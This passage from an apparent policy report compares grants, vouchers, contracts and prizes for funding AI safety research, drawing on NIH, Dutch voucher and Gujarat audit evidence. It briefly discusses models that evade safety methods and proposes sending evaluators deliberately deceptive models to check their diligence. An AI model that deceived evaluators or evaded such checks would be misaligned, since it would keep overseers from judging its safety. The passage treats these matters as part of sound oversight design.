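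Other governments have made smaller or more specialised grants. The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme awarded $10.9 million in 2023, in partnership with Open Philanthropy. The Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes are partners in the Alignment Project, which lets them share one call for proposals and one pool of applicants instead of each setting up its own.

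### What rejected applications cost

At least 740 of the 800 applications to the Alignment Project won no funding. If all 800 took 20 working days each to prepare, and a researcher works 220 days a year, applying would have taken about 73 person-years. At £100,000 per person-year, including overheads, that would have cost £7.3 million, or 27 percent of the money on offer.

That figure is too high, because only the 101 shortlisted applicants wrote a full proposal. If the first form took three days and the full proposal 20, the total falls to about 20 person-years, or £2 million. The two-stage design saved researchers perhaps 50 person-years of work.

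The assumed 20 days is not too high for a full proposal. *On the Time Spent Preparing Grant Proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) surveyed Australian scientists who had applied to the country's main medical research funder. New proposals took an average of 38 working days, and resubmitted ones took 28. The 3,727 proposals in that year's round took about 550 years of work in total, and roughly four in five failed. Applicants who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to succeed.

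A low success rate can increase this waste. In *Contest Models Highlight Inherent Inefficiencies of Scientific Funding Competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2019) treat a grant round as a contest in which applicants put in effort to outdo each other. Some of the effort improves the research, but much of it only improves the proposal. In their model, when the funder can pay for very few projects, the scientific value lost to applying can be about as large as the value the funded research adds. They propose drawing lots among the proposals that pass a basic quality test, since nobody gains from polishing a proposal that is already good enough to enter the draw.

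Some private funders make the first step even shorter. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) is a call for work on how smaller powers can make AI safer. The initial application should take under an hour, and the foundation promises a final decision within eight weeks. The Alignment Project's timetable was about as fast, with decisions due eight to ten weeks after the deadline, but the institute did not announce the winners until February 2026.

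When a busy scientist can use a language model to write a proposal in an afternoon instead of a month, a funder learns much less from her willingness to write it. Funders also receive more applications without having more expert reviewers to assess them. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, is responding to both problems. According to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI* (2026), its changes from October 2026 include interviews for higher-risk awards, trials of early rejection by staff, and wider use of "distributed" review, in which applicants assess each other's proposals.

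### Can reviewers tell good research in advance?

The case for grants depends on whether reviewers can recognise promising projects. The best evidence on this comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research.

*Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) compared the review scores of more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 with the publications, citations and patents that followed. After controlling for the scientist's earlier record, institution and field, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 19 percent fewer high-impact papers. Reviewers therefore seem to add information that a funder could not get from a CV alone.

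Reviewers are much worse at telling strong proposals apart. *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same kind of data, but only for grants that reviewers had ranked in the top fifth. Within that group, the scores poorly predicted which projects would turn out well. *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (Pier and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 43 reviewers assessed 25 NIH applications. Two reviewers of the same application agreed no more than reviewers of different ones.

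These findings are more compatible than they look. Suppose that the true quality of 800 proposals follows a bell curve, and that reviewers' scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality. The top 7.5 percent by score would still be, on average, 0.94 standard deviations better than the typical application. Perfect reviewers would achieve 1.89 and a lottery zero. Imperfect review is therefore well worth having when applications vary a lot. Among 101 proposals that have already survived a first cut, quality varies less and the outcome depends more on luck. A lottery among these finalists would sacrifice less quality than one among all 800, and would save the panel some debate.

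Reviewers in AI safety probably have a harder job than those at the NIH. Medical fields broadly agree on what a good experiment looks like, while alignment researchers disagree about whether whole approaches, such as mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour, have any chance of working in time. A panel whose members all believe in one approach might give very consistent scores and all be wrong. The coalition lets each funder apply its own criteria, which offers some protection if the funders really do disagree.

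Applicants also know what they would do without the money, and reviewers cannot check it. The UK AI Security Institute asks Challenge Fund applicants to propose research that would not happen without its support (*Grants*), but any competent applicant will claim this additionality.

*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) measures how much extra research NIH grants produce. It compares applicants just above the funding line with applicants just below it, who should have been about equally good. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7 percent, probably because many rejected applicants found other funding and continued their research.

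A safety funder can do better than this if it changes what people work on. An economist who moves from auctions to AI may publish no more papers than before, but the public still gains some safety research. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), which studied NIH calls for research on particular topics, found that it takes a substantial amount of money to get scientists to change direction even slightly. Grants for newcomers may therefore need to exceed the cost of the project, and the Alignment Project's offer of an experienced researcher to talk to could matter as much as the cash, because it makes the move easier.

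### After the award

The Alignment Project's grants have stricter terms than most descriptions of grants suggest, including the one at the start of this section. The UK AI Security Institute pays monthly in arrears, once the researcher has reported on agreed milestones, and reviews a final report to see whether she achieved the agreed outcomes. According to the institute's *How to apply*, its funding agreement is standard and non-negotiable, though other members of the coalition may use different terms.

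These conditions protect public money against a team that takes the grant and does nothing. They offer less protection against a team that does only the easy part of the work, because careful thought is no easier to verify under a grant than under a contract. They can also discourage sensible changes of plan. If a researcher discovers partway through that her question was the wrong one, continuing to work on it may still be the safest way to get the next payment.

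Payment in arrears also makes grants harder for small organisations to use. A project that spends £450,000 over a year needs £37,500 a month, which somebody has to cover until the institute's money arrives. A university can do this easily, but a new non-profit with three employees may not be able to unless the institute pays in advance, which it does only in exceptional cases.

The sponsor is probably a better safeguard than the paperwork, because she knows the field and can tell an honest failure from a lazy one. But the funder cannot easily take back money for work that was merely uninspired, so the sponsor's opinion matters mainly when the researcher wants something else, such as a second grant or a reference.

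Renewal can therefore do some of the work that enforcement cannot. Suppose a researcher would gain £20,000 worth of benefit by neglecting the project for a paper in her old field. The funder has a 50 percent chance of noticing, and would then refuse her next application. She would otherwise have a 60 percent chance of winning the next grant, which is worth £100,000 to her. If π is the chance that there will be a next round, neglecting the project costs her

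π × 0.5 × 0.6 × £100,000 = π × £30,000.

If she is sure there will be another round, she stands to lose £30,000 and sticks to the project, but if she thinks the chance is only even, she stands to lose £15,000 and the other paper looks more attractive. The incentive works here only if she puts the chance of another round above two thirds. Many researchers would do the work anyway because they care about it, or because other funders would hear if they did not. But a funder that relies on the prospect of renewal needs researchers to believe that it will still be making grants.

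### Long grants and permission to fail

Another serious drawback of renewal is that it can penalize researchers for taking a good risk. Suppose a researcher has two years ahead of her. Safe work produces a result worth 1 each year, or 2 in total. An exploratory project produces nothing in the first year but has a 20 percent chance of making the second year worth 10. If it fails, she returns to safe work and produces 1 in the second year. The exploratory project is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 on average, so the public would like her to try it.

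Now suppose her grant lasts one year and the funder renews it only if she has a result. Safe work guarantees her a second year, while exploration carries an 80 percent chance of losing her funding. Unless she loves the idea, she will choose the safe work. A two-year grant removes the problem. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) derives the general rule that anyone who wants exploration should tolerate early failure and reward long-term success.

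A funder that is patient with unlucky researchers who are exploring new ideas will also be patient with idle ones, because after a year neither has anything to show. How long a funder can reasonably wait depends on how well it can tell them apart.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested the idea on 73 biomedical scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American philanthropy, appointed as investigators in the mid-1990s. The institute funds people instead of projects. It commits for five years, is lenient at the first review, and gradually winds down funding for those it drops. The study compared these investigators with about 400 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied mostly on NIH grants, which had shorter cycles, required a defined project and were hard to renew after a failure.

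The Hughes institute chose scientists who were already doing well, so simply comparing them with prize winners would have been misleading. The paper instead gave more weight to prize winners whose careers had looked like those of the Hughes investigators, and compared how each group's output changed over time. A Hughes appointment raised a scientist's number of publications by 39 percent, and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. The investigators also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier paper. More hits and more flops are what one would expect from people who had started to take bigger risks.

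By this standard, the Alignment Project's grants are short. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that the institute funds directly, and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. One applicant asked how a team could hire anybody when work was supposed to begin within two weeks of the decision, and every month spent recruiting would leave less time for the project. A six-month grant is unlikely to persuade a mathematician to leave her field, though it suits a researcher who already has a team and a half-finished idea.

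The study does not show that a safety funder should simply copy the Hughes institute. It could not separate the effect of longer funding from the effects of more money, more freedom and prestige, because the appointment brought all four at once. The Hughes judges may also have seen promise that did not show up in candidates' publication records. The scientists they chose were already proven and had their own laboratories, whereas funders in a young field have to back many people with no record in it, which makes a five-year commitment much riskier.

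A biologist may wait months for the result of a single experiment, while someone studying a language model can often run one overnight. Several generations of models can also be released in five years, so a project that studies the quirks of one model could be obsolete within two. The argument for long grants is strongest for theory, such as work on what training can guarantee about any model, and weakest for testing today's systems.

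The comparison also relies on citations, which measure influence tolerably well in biology. But a widely cited safety method can still fail against a model that acts to evade it. Nobody has yet shown that longer grants produce safety research that makes AI systems less dangerous, and this would be hard to show because there is no agreed way to measure that effect.

### When the second round does not come

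When the UK AI Security Institute announced its first winners in February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. But by August the institute had written in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although it expected to run further academic grants. No new round appears to have opened by early October.

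In the earlier example's terms, π had fallen. Grantees who had hoped to renew had less reason to impress the institute. The 41 shortlisted teams that won nothing had spent a month on proposals that they could have improved and resubmitted with much less work than starting again. A researcher considering a move into alignment, but needing several years of support to make it worthwhile, had a reason to stay where she was.

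Some of the people who ran the programme have also left. Irving and other members of the institute's alignment team founded a non-profit called Resolution in 2026 to work on the theory of alignment. There is no public evidence that their departure caused the change of plan, but it exposes a weakness in any scheme that relies on expert sponsors. A few people hold much of the funder's knowledge about its grantees, and other organisations would like to hire them.

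Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a single grant several times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. It has firmly committed $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs.

A government could not easily hand out money this way. A private funder can back people it knows without answering to anyone if the choice looks like favouritism, but a ministry that did the same would have to explain itself to 740 disappointed applicants. An open call also finds people insiders don't know. But a government could copy the structure by guaranteeing a team's core funding for several years and making a further payment depend on easily checked facts, such as whether the team has hired the people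 it said it would. That would give researchers some security without asking an auditor to judge their ideas. The extra £120 million in the October Budget would fund about four more rounds the size of the first, if the institute chose to spend it on grants.

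## Could vouchers let users choose who does the research?

A voucher scheme lets a user, such as a hospital that has bought an AI system, decide what it wants to know and whom to hire to find out. It doesn't need a grant panel, which has to guess which proposals will turn out well while applicants spend weeks trying to persuade it.

Competition between suppliers is supposed to replace the panel's judgement. A supplier that does careless work should lose customers to a better one. But this works only if customers can recognise careless work and have a reason to avoid it.

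### How a voucher works

A Dutch scheme from 2004 offered small companies vouchers worth up to €7,500 to spend at a university or another public research institute (Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg, 2006, *Do innovation vouchers help SMEs to cross the bridge towards science?*). The ministry behind the scheme hoped to introduce these companies to researchers they had never hired.

Small companies in most industries were eligible if they had received no more than €100,000 in subsidies over three years. They did not have to name a research question or an institute when they applied, and the ministry estimated the paperwork at 30 minutes. On the first day 1,044 companies applied for 100 vouchers, so a notary drew lots. Together the applicants spent at most about 65 working days on forms, compared with the roughly 20 person-years estimated earlier for the Alignment Project.

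A winning company had until the end of the year to define a question and choose an institute from the ministry's list. It gave the institute the voucher when it commissioned the work, and the institute claimed the money from the government after finishing. The company paid anything above €7,500 itself. It could not sell the voucher or exchange it for cash, but up to ten companies could combine theirs to pay for one larger project.

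At the end of a project, the company declared that the institute had completed it to the company's satisfaction, but no official judged whether the research was good or would benefit anyone else. Cornet and colleagues acknowledge that allocating vouchers without considering a project's social value may be a disadvantage. This would matter more for safety research, where benefits to other people are the main reason for spending public money.

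### What the trials found

The Dutch government awarded the vouchers by lottery, so comparing winners with losers should show the effect of the voucher itself. Cornet and colleagues interviewed 71 winners and 242 losers. In the last three months of 2004, 87 percent of the winners commissioned research from a public institute, compared with 8 percent of the losers.

Out of every ten vouchers, eight therefore paid for new projects, one paid for a project that would have happened anyway, and one went unused. The unused voucher cost nothing, so the government paid for nine projects to get eight additional ones:

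9 × €7,500 ÷ 8 ≈ €8,440 per additional project.

Seven of the 62 winners who commissioned research said they would have bought the same work later anyway. Excluding these seven raises the cost to roughly €9,500.

This is much higher additionality than that of the NIH grants, partly because few of these companies would have paid for research themselves. More than half had never commissioned any from an institute, most often because they thought it too expensive. Such a company will probably buy some research if given €7,500 that it can spend on nothing else. About 72 percent of the winners' projects cost exactly €7,500, which suggests that companies and institutes fitted the work to the voucher. Nearly a third of the companies that rated their projects were unhappy with the value for money, even though most winners had contributed nothing.

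The later evidence is mixed. *The effectiveness of the innovation voucher 2004 and 2005* (Cornet, van der Steeg and Vroomen, 2007) found some evidence that vouchers helped companies improve their production processes, but none that they led to new or better products. Companies that won a voucher did not work with public institutes more often in the following year and a half. However, half of the companies with a 2004 voucher did not respond to the survey, and those that did may have been more satisfied.

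*The long-term impact of Dutch innovation vouchers* (Roelandt and van der Wiel, 2020), a longer study, avoided this problem by using official records from 2004 to 2016. It found that after 12 years the winners were 4 percent more likely to have survived, spent 12 percent more hours on research and employed 12 percent more people, but it found no significant direct effect on productivity. These results can fit with the earlier survey, because a company may start doing its own research without going back to the university.

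Still, the average applicant in 2004 had about 20 employees, so 12 percent means more than two extra jobs. That is a surprisingly large effect for €7,500, and the summary gives no margin of error. Roelandt and van der Wiel also worked for the ministry responsible for the policy. Their use of a lottery and official records makes the finding hard to dismiss, but another country should try to repeat the result before relying on it.

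Nesta's *Creative Credits* (2013) reports a shorter-lived effect from a British trial that gave small businesses credits to spend on creative services. According to What Works Growth, the organisers awarded credits at random to 150 of 672 eligible firms and used 301 others for comparison. Nesta found that the recipients innovated more and increased their sales faster in the six months after their projects, but both advantages had disappeared after 12 months.

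All these trials measured the work companies commissioned or how the companies fared afterwards. They did not measure benefits to the public, and none concerned AI safety. They show that vouchers can get companies to buy research, but a safety scheme would also need the research to prevent harm.

Asking companies to pay part of the cost would not solve this problem, because it would screen out the kind of project that most needs public money. Cornet and colleagues suggest a contribution to discourage applicants who expect little benefit, which makes sense for product research. But suppose a £10,000 safety test would save a company £1,000 and the public £50,000. If the company has to contribute £2,000, it will not apply, although the total benefit is about five times the cost.

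### When choice improves quality

Patients in Stockholm could not choose which ambulance served them, which may be one reason the private ones did worse. Hart and colleagues explain why choice might matter by considering a market where users can judge quality and many suppliers compete for them.

A supplier in that market bears the loss from its own shortcuts, because users will pay less for worse work, and it collects the full value of any improvement. Its profit therefore rises and falls with the total gain in the ownership model, so it does what is best for the public without any official telling it to.

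Real users will miss some differences in quality. Hart and colleagues do not work out this intermediate case, but their model can be extended to cover it. Let θ be the share of any difference in quality that users notice and are willing to pay for. In the notation of the ownership model, the supplier then maximises

c(*e*) − θb(*e*) + θq(*i*) − *e* − *i*.

The following figures use the earlier example of a deception test in which shortcuts do a lot of damage (β = 0.9, *k* = 1).

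| Share of quality differences that users notice (θ) | Total gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| A quarter | 0.80 |
| Half | 1.23 |
| All | 1.53 |

In the same example, a government contract produced a gain of 0.85 and in-house provision 1.06. Vouchers do better than both once users notice about two fifths of the differences in quality, so the users do not have to be experts. If they notice nothing, vouchers are by far the worst choice. (Because a voucher has a fixed value, a better supplier would attract more customers instead of charging a higher price. The formula treats the two rewards as equivalent.)

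Vouchers also work only if users want the kind of quality that the public wants. Hart and colleagues consider letting convicts choose their prisons, and conclude that prisons would compete by allowing gangs and drugs, and perhaps even easy escapes. Convicts could assess these services very well, but the public doesn't want prisons to offer them. Judges might choose better on convicts' behalf, but a judge who wanted a harsher sentence could deliberately pick a bad prison.

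Hart and colleagues think the case for school vouchers is extremely strong, because parents can assess a school and want a good one. They are less confident about hospital vouchers, because patients often cannot tell when a hospital has saved money by leaving out care they needed. Similarly, a company that hires someone to test its AI system often cannot tell whether the tester has left out necessary work. If the company hopes to show the results to customers or a regulator, it may also prefer a lenient tester, much as a convict with a voucher might choose a lenient prison.

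### Computing for independent researchers

Researchers buying computing time come closest to the well-informed customers in the theory. They can see how fast the machines run and how often they fail, and their own work suffers if they choose badly. A government could give each researcher a voucher to spend with any approved cloud company. If one company were slow or expensive, she could run her next experiment with another.

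Credits that only one supplier accepts, such as those for Tinker, give users no choice of supplier. A voucher that several developers accept might not give them a useful choice either, because a researcher studying why one model deceives its users cannot learn much by testing a competitor's model. Vouchers should therefore work better for research on models that anyone can download than for research on a developer's private models, because many cloud companies can run the downloadable ones.

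The stated value of such credits can also be misleading. A developer that donates credits worth £1 million at its normal prices may spend much less on providing the computing. The researcher still benefits, but a government comparing the donation with a £1 million grant should ask what the same computing would cost elsewhere. A government buying the credits itself should ask for a discount.

Someone must still decide which researchers are eligible for computing vouchers. A meter can record how many hours of computing a researcher used, but not whether she spent them on safety or on improving a commercial product. The scheme could give small amounts to any qualified applicant and ask for a short published account of the work before providing more. Researchers also need salaries, so computing vouchers would probably work best as an addition to grants.

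### Tests for small companies that use AI

A clinic might use a chatbot to answer patients' questions without having trained the underlying model or employing anyone who knows how to test it. The clinic could use a voucher to pay an outside company to check whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice or reveals medical records. It would have good reason to want an honest answer, because a bad chatbot could harm its patients and damage its reputation.

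The problem with vouchers is that users may not know whom to hire. EDB (2026), Singapore's economic development agency, reports that companies struggle to identify capable testers because there is no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm. In May 2026 Singapore announced a scheme to accredit such firms, which it planned to open in the third quarter. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) describes the result as an accredited list of outside testers.

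The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator, runs the scheme. It assesses each firm's technical skill, track record, finances and capacity to do the work, according to its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. Firms pay no fee and must renew their accreditation after 12 months. The foundation may also introduce them to potential customers. In August, CREST, which accredits cybersecurity companies, launched its own accreditation for firms that test the security of AI systems. Tarre (2026) reports in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* that buyers had lacked a recognised way to judge whether a tester had the necessary expertise.

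Accreditation helps with hidden information, because a clinic can rule out testers that have never shown they can do the job. It helps much less with hidden action, because a firm that did careful work for its assessors can still give the clinic's chatbot a quick, superficial test, and the clinic may never find out. The foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. Tests cover an agreed set of risks at one point in time, so the results may be of little use if the chatbot's underlying model changes the following month.

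South Korea has already built the payment side of such a system. According to the OECD, the country's AI vouchers have supported more than 1,000 projects since 2020. A company chooses an AI product from a registered supplier, and the supplier claims the government's share of the price from a public agency. The government pays up to 80 percent for small companies, usually with a limit of 200 million won (about $138,500) per voucher. Companies can cover part of their share with staff time and other resources, so they may need to pay as little as 2 to 5 percent of the cost in cash.

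The prospect of subsidised customers quickly attracted suppliers. The register grew from 553 firms in 2020 to more than 2,000 in 2023, although the programme supported only 251 projects that year. A government that offered testing vouchers might therefore attract plenty of testers, but it would need a stricter way to decide who was competent. An evaluation found that sales at companies with vouchers grew by about 30 percent relative to others. However, innovative companies may have been more likely to apply, and higher sales would not show that their AI systems were safe. The government has since cut the annual budget from 98 billion won in 2022 to 27.6 billion in 2025, partly because it decided that the programme had largely succeeded in creating a market.

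The Korean vouchers pay companies to adopt AI, while Singapore's scheme certifies testers without giving their customers any money. Neither is a voucher for frontier safety research. But a government could combine the two by reserving part of each adoption voucher to pay an accredited tester. Ten percent of the usual Korean maximum is about $13,850. The company using the AI should choose the tester, since the supplier would be tempted to recommend a lenient one.

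Such a scheme would mostly buy a service for individual companies. To produce knowledge that others can use, the government could require testers to send it anonymised records of the failures they find. It could also let companies combine their vouchers, as the Dutch rule does. Ten clinics with €7,500 each could then spend €75,000 on a serious investigation of a model they all use, instead of paying for ten shallow tests that find the same fault.

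### Letting developers choose their examiners

A government could also give frontier developers vouchers to hire outside evaluators, specialists who test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Developers would be knowledgeable customers because they employ people who can read an evaluation and quickly tell whether it was thorough.

The kind of evaluator a developer wants depends on who will read the report. A developer that plans to fix a model before release may want the harshest evaluator it can find. If the report will go to a regulator or to customers, an evaluator known for finding serious problems becomes less attractive. Giving the developer more choice could then make the public worse off, because the developer is well equipped to find the evaluator most likely to reassure everybody. It is also doubtful that vouchers would lead to more evaluations, since a large developer can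 afford to hire evaluators without public help.

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide strong evidence of what can go wrong. Since 1996 the state has required many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Auditors must renew their certification every two years. They cannot audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike them off for inaccurate reports.

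These precautions failed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) checked the auditors' work and found that 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors had apparently reported measurements they never took.

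The researchers then tried a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half of the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For each of the others, the researchers picked an auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

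Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them. Because the same firms reported differently under different incentives, a shortage of honest or skilled auditors cannot explain the false reports under the old system.

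About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came mostly from the worst polluters, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly.

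Duflo and colleagues introduced several changes together, so they could not say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But the researchers expected the changes to reinforce each other. Paying auditors more, for example, would achieve little if a plant could still choose an auditor willing to take a bribe.

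For AI, a government could collect a fee from each developer, choose an evaluator and pay it from a common fund. This would no longer be a voucher scheme, because the developer wouldn't choose its evaluator. Repeat tests would make lenient reports riskier for the evaluator. Suppose a developer hints that a friendly report will lead to another job worth £20,000 in profit. If there is a one-in-five chance of a repeat test that would expose the evaluator, being caught must cost it more than £100,000 to make honesty the better choice. A loss that large might mean losing several years of assignments from the fund.

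An AI evaluation would be harder to check than a pollution reading. Two teams measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two honest teams looking for deception in a model may find different things. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman that could help, in which the principal changes something at random and sees whether the agent reports the change. A government could do this by occasionally sending evaluators a model that it had deliberately trained to deceive. If an evaluator regularly missed the planted flaws, that would give reason to doubt its work, though finding them would not prove that it could find subtler flaws that nobody had planted.

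Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. The Gujarat experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year, but very few organisations may be able to test whether a frontier model could help someone make biological weapons. Developers could also reasonably object to giving an unfamiliar firm access to confidential information. The Gujarat factories had a reason to clean up because the regulator could punish them. Honest reports about AI models would achieve less if no one had the power to act on them.

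A government that wants to keep some choice could give evaluation vouchers to a developer's large customers instead. A group of hospitals deciding whether to buy a model would want to know its faults before signing, and could employ someone who understood the results. But it would spend the voucher on faults that matter to hospitals, and would have little reason to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

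## How can a government buy safety research under contract?

A government can hire an outside supplier under contract, which lets it choose the research topic without running its own laboratory. It can use contracts for questions it cannot leave to voucher holders, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The drawback of a contract is that officials must describe what they want before the research begins. How much trouble this causes depends on how predictable the research is and how the government pays for it.

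### What officials can put in writing

In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute hired RAND Europe, a research organisation, to work out how the government could monitor the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure such as energy and water. RAND's contract is with the institute's parent department, DSIT. The contract, *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (DSIT, 2025), divides six months of work into five deliverables, each with a due date and a payment. RAND had to deliver a project schedule by 30 January, a map of AI use and its risks by 9 February, draft monitoring frameworks for energy and water by 30 March, a draft for all sectors by 25 May and the tested version by 29 June. DSIT (2026) gives the price as £348,959, about £1,000 below the maximum budget.

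Anyone can check whether these deliverables arrived on time and cover energy and water. A government buying dangerous-capability tests could likewise ask for 500 virology questions with answers, or assessments of six models a year. It could also ask for a threat model, which describes step by step how an attacker might use an AI system and where the system would help most.

Insight and diligence are much harder to specify in a contract. DSIT planned to judge RAND's performance by whether it answered queries within two working days, communicated openly and met its milestones. RAND could meet all of these criteria and still overlook the most dangerous use of AI in a water company. The department therefore also required an independent quality check and had three people on its own side sign off the final work. These three can reject a thin report, but a contract cannot make a supplier notice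 something that nobody expected.

If RAND found something unexpected, the department could widen the project only through a formal contract variation that RAND accepted. RAND could hold out for better terms, since it might be the only one that understood the problem.

### Who pays when the plan changes?

Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier receives an agreed sum whatever the work costs, so it keeps any savings and pays for any overrun. In 2011 Boeing agreed to develop a refuelling aircraft for the US Air Force largely on these terms, and it has since lost more than $7 billion on the programme. Under cost reimbursement, the government pays the supplier's actual costs plus a fee, so it bears any overrun instead. A time-and-materials contract, which pays an agreed rate for each day worked, has much the same effect.

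Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis explain in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (2001) why buyers of complicated things often avoid fixed-price contracts. One of their examples is the Getty Center, an art museum in Los Angeles. Its plans had to change repeatedly because the builders hit an unexpected landslide and an earthquake later cracked welds in the steel frame. Under a fixed price, the buyer has to negotiate each change with a contractor who is already on the site, whereas under cost reimbursement the contractor does the extra work and sends the bill.

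In their model, the buyer chooses both how to pay and how detailed a specification to write. Suppose a fixed price would lead a supplier to save £100,000, but renegotiating after a change of plan would cost the two sides £300,000 in delay and legal fees. The chance of such a change is one in two with a rough specification and one in ten with a detailed one. Writing the detailed specification costs £20,000 for a routine project, such as running existing tests on a new model. It costs £200,000 for an exploratory project, because officials must first investigate much of what they want the supplier to find out. The table shows the gain or loss compared with reimbursing costs under a rough specification.

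| | Routine project | Exploratory project |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, detailed specification | +£50,000 | −£130,000 |
| Fixed price, rough specification | −£50,000 | −£50,000 |
| Cost reimbursement, rough specification | 0 | 0 |

The routine project should have a detailed specification and a fixed price, while the exploratory one should have a rough specification and cost reimbursement. Bajari and Tadelis reach the same conclusion for procurement in general. They attribute the expense to adapting the contract later, so their argument holds even if the supplier is honest and knows no more than the buyer at the start.

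Some evidence suggests that the costs of adapting contracts are large. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) estimated that they made up 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid for highway paving in California. Paving a road is far more predictable than testing a model for deception, so the share could well be higher for safety research.

Cost reimbursement also weakens the incentive to cut corners, as in the cost-quality model, but it gives the supplier less reason to finish. A government that pays by the day needs someone who can judge whether another month of investigation is worthwhile.

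Many research contracts, including RAND's, use staged milestones, with a payment for each agreed piece of work. The government then loses less if the supplier fails early, and the two sides can discuss changes at the end of each stage. If the payments are fixed, though, each stage is itself a fixed-price contract, and a discovery mid-stage can cause the same dispute as in any other fixed-price contract.

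With a prize, the government pays only whoever solves a stated problem. DARPA, the US defence research agency, used one for its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025. Teams built AI systems to find and repair software flaws. DARPA had planted flaws so it could count how many each system caught. The winning team received $4 million. DARPA also gave seven small companies $1 million each to take part, because a prize otherwise favours teams that can afford to work for two years and win nothing.

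| | Who bears the risk? | How easily can the terms change? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | The supplier pays for overruns | With difficulty, because each change reopens the price |
| Cost reimbursement | The government pays for overruns | Easily, while the budget lasts |
| Staged milestones | The two share it, stage by stage | Most easily between stages |
| Prize | Entrants pay for failure | Hardly at all once entrants have started work |

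A prize also needs a target that will still matter when someone meets it. In 2022 the privately funded Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. This condition was clear and measurable, and eleven entries won a third prize, though none met the higher standards. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Jason Wei and colleagues then tried the eleven tasks on still larger models and found that performance kept getting worse with size on only four.

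### Paying by the benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains why paying a fixed price for each benchmark can be worse than offering no incentive at all, even though benchmarks are easy to count.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom begin with the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teaching children to think for themselves also matters, but no test measures it well. A teacher whose salary depends on the scores will take time away from it to prepare pupils for the test, even if she is working harder than before.

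Now take a researcher who writes test questions and also checks whether they measure what they are supposed to. Let *t*₁ be her hours of writing and *t*₂ her hours of checking, and suppose that an hour of either is equally tiring. The government can count questions but can't observe checking, so it pays her

*w* + *p* × *t*₁,

where *w* is a fixed salary and *p* is the bonus for the questions she writes in an hour. An extra hour of writing earns her *p* and an extra hour of checking earns nothing. If she cares only about money and effort, any bonus above zero moves all her time to writing.

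Without a bonus, she has no reason to favour either task and will divide her time as the government asks. Suppose she is content to work 40 hours a week on salary, and the benchmark's value is *t*₁ × *t*₂, where *t*₁ is the hours she spends writing questions and *t*₂ the hours she spends checking them, because neither task is worth anything without the other. Twenty hours on each produces a value of 400. Now suppose a bonus persuades her to work 50 hours, and she spends 45 of them writing questions and, out of professional pride, five checking them. The value is then 45 × 5 = 225, which is 44 percent lower even though she works 25 percent more hours.

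Holmström and Milgrom show that the best bonus in such a case can be exactly zero, even though the government can measure one of the tasks perfectly. The result holds only if people will do some work without a bonus. That is plausible for safety researchers who care about the problem, but less so for a company that will move its best staff to another client.

A government could easily misjudge a model's knowledge of viruses if the test questions are bad. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) rechecked part of a benchmark that developers had used for years and found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions it examined. Some had the wrong answer marked as correct, and others were too unclear to answer.

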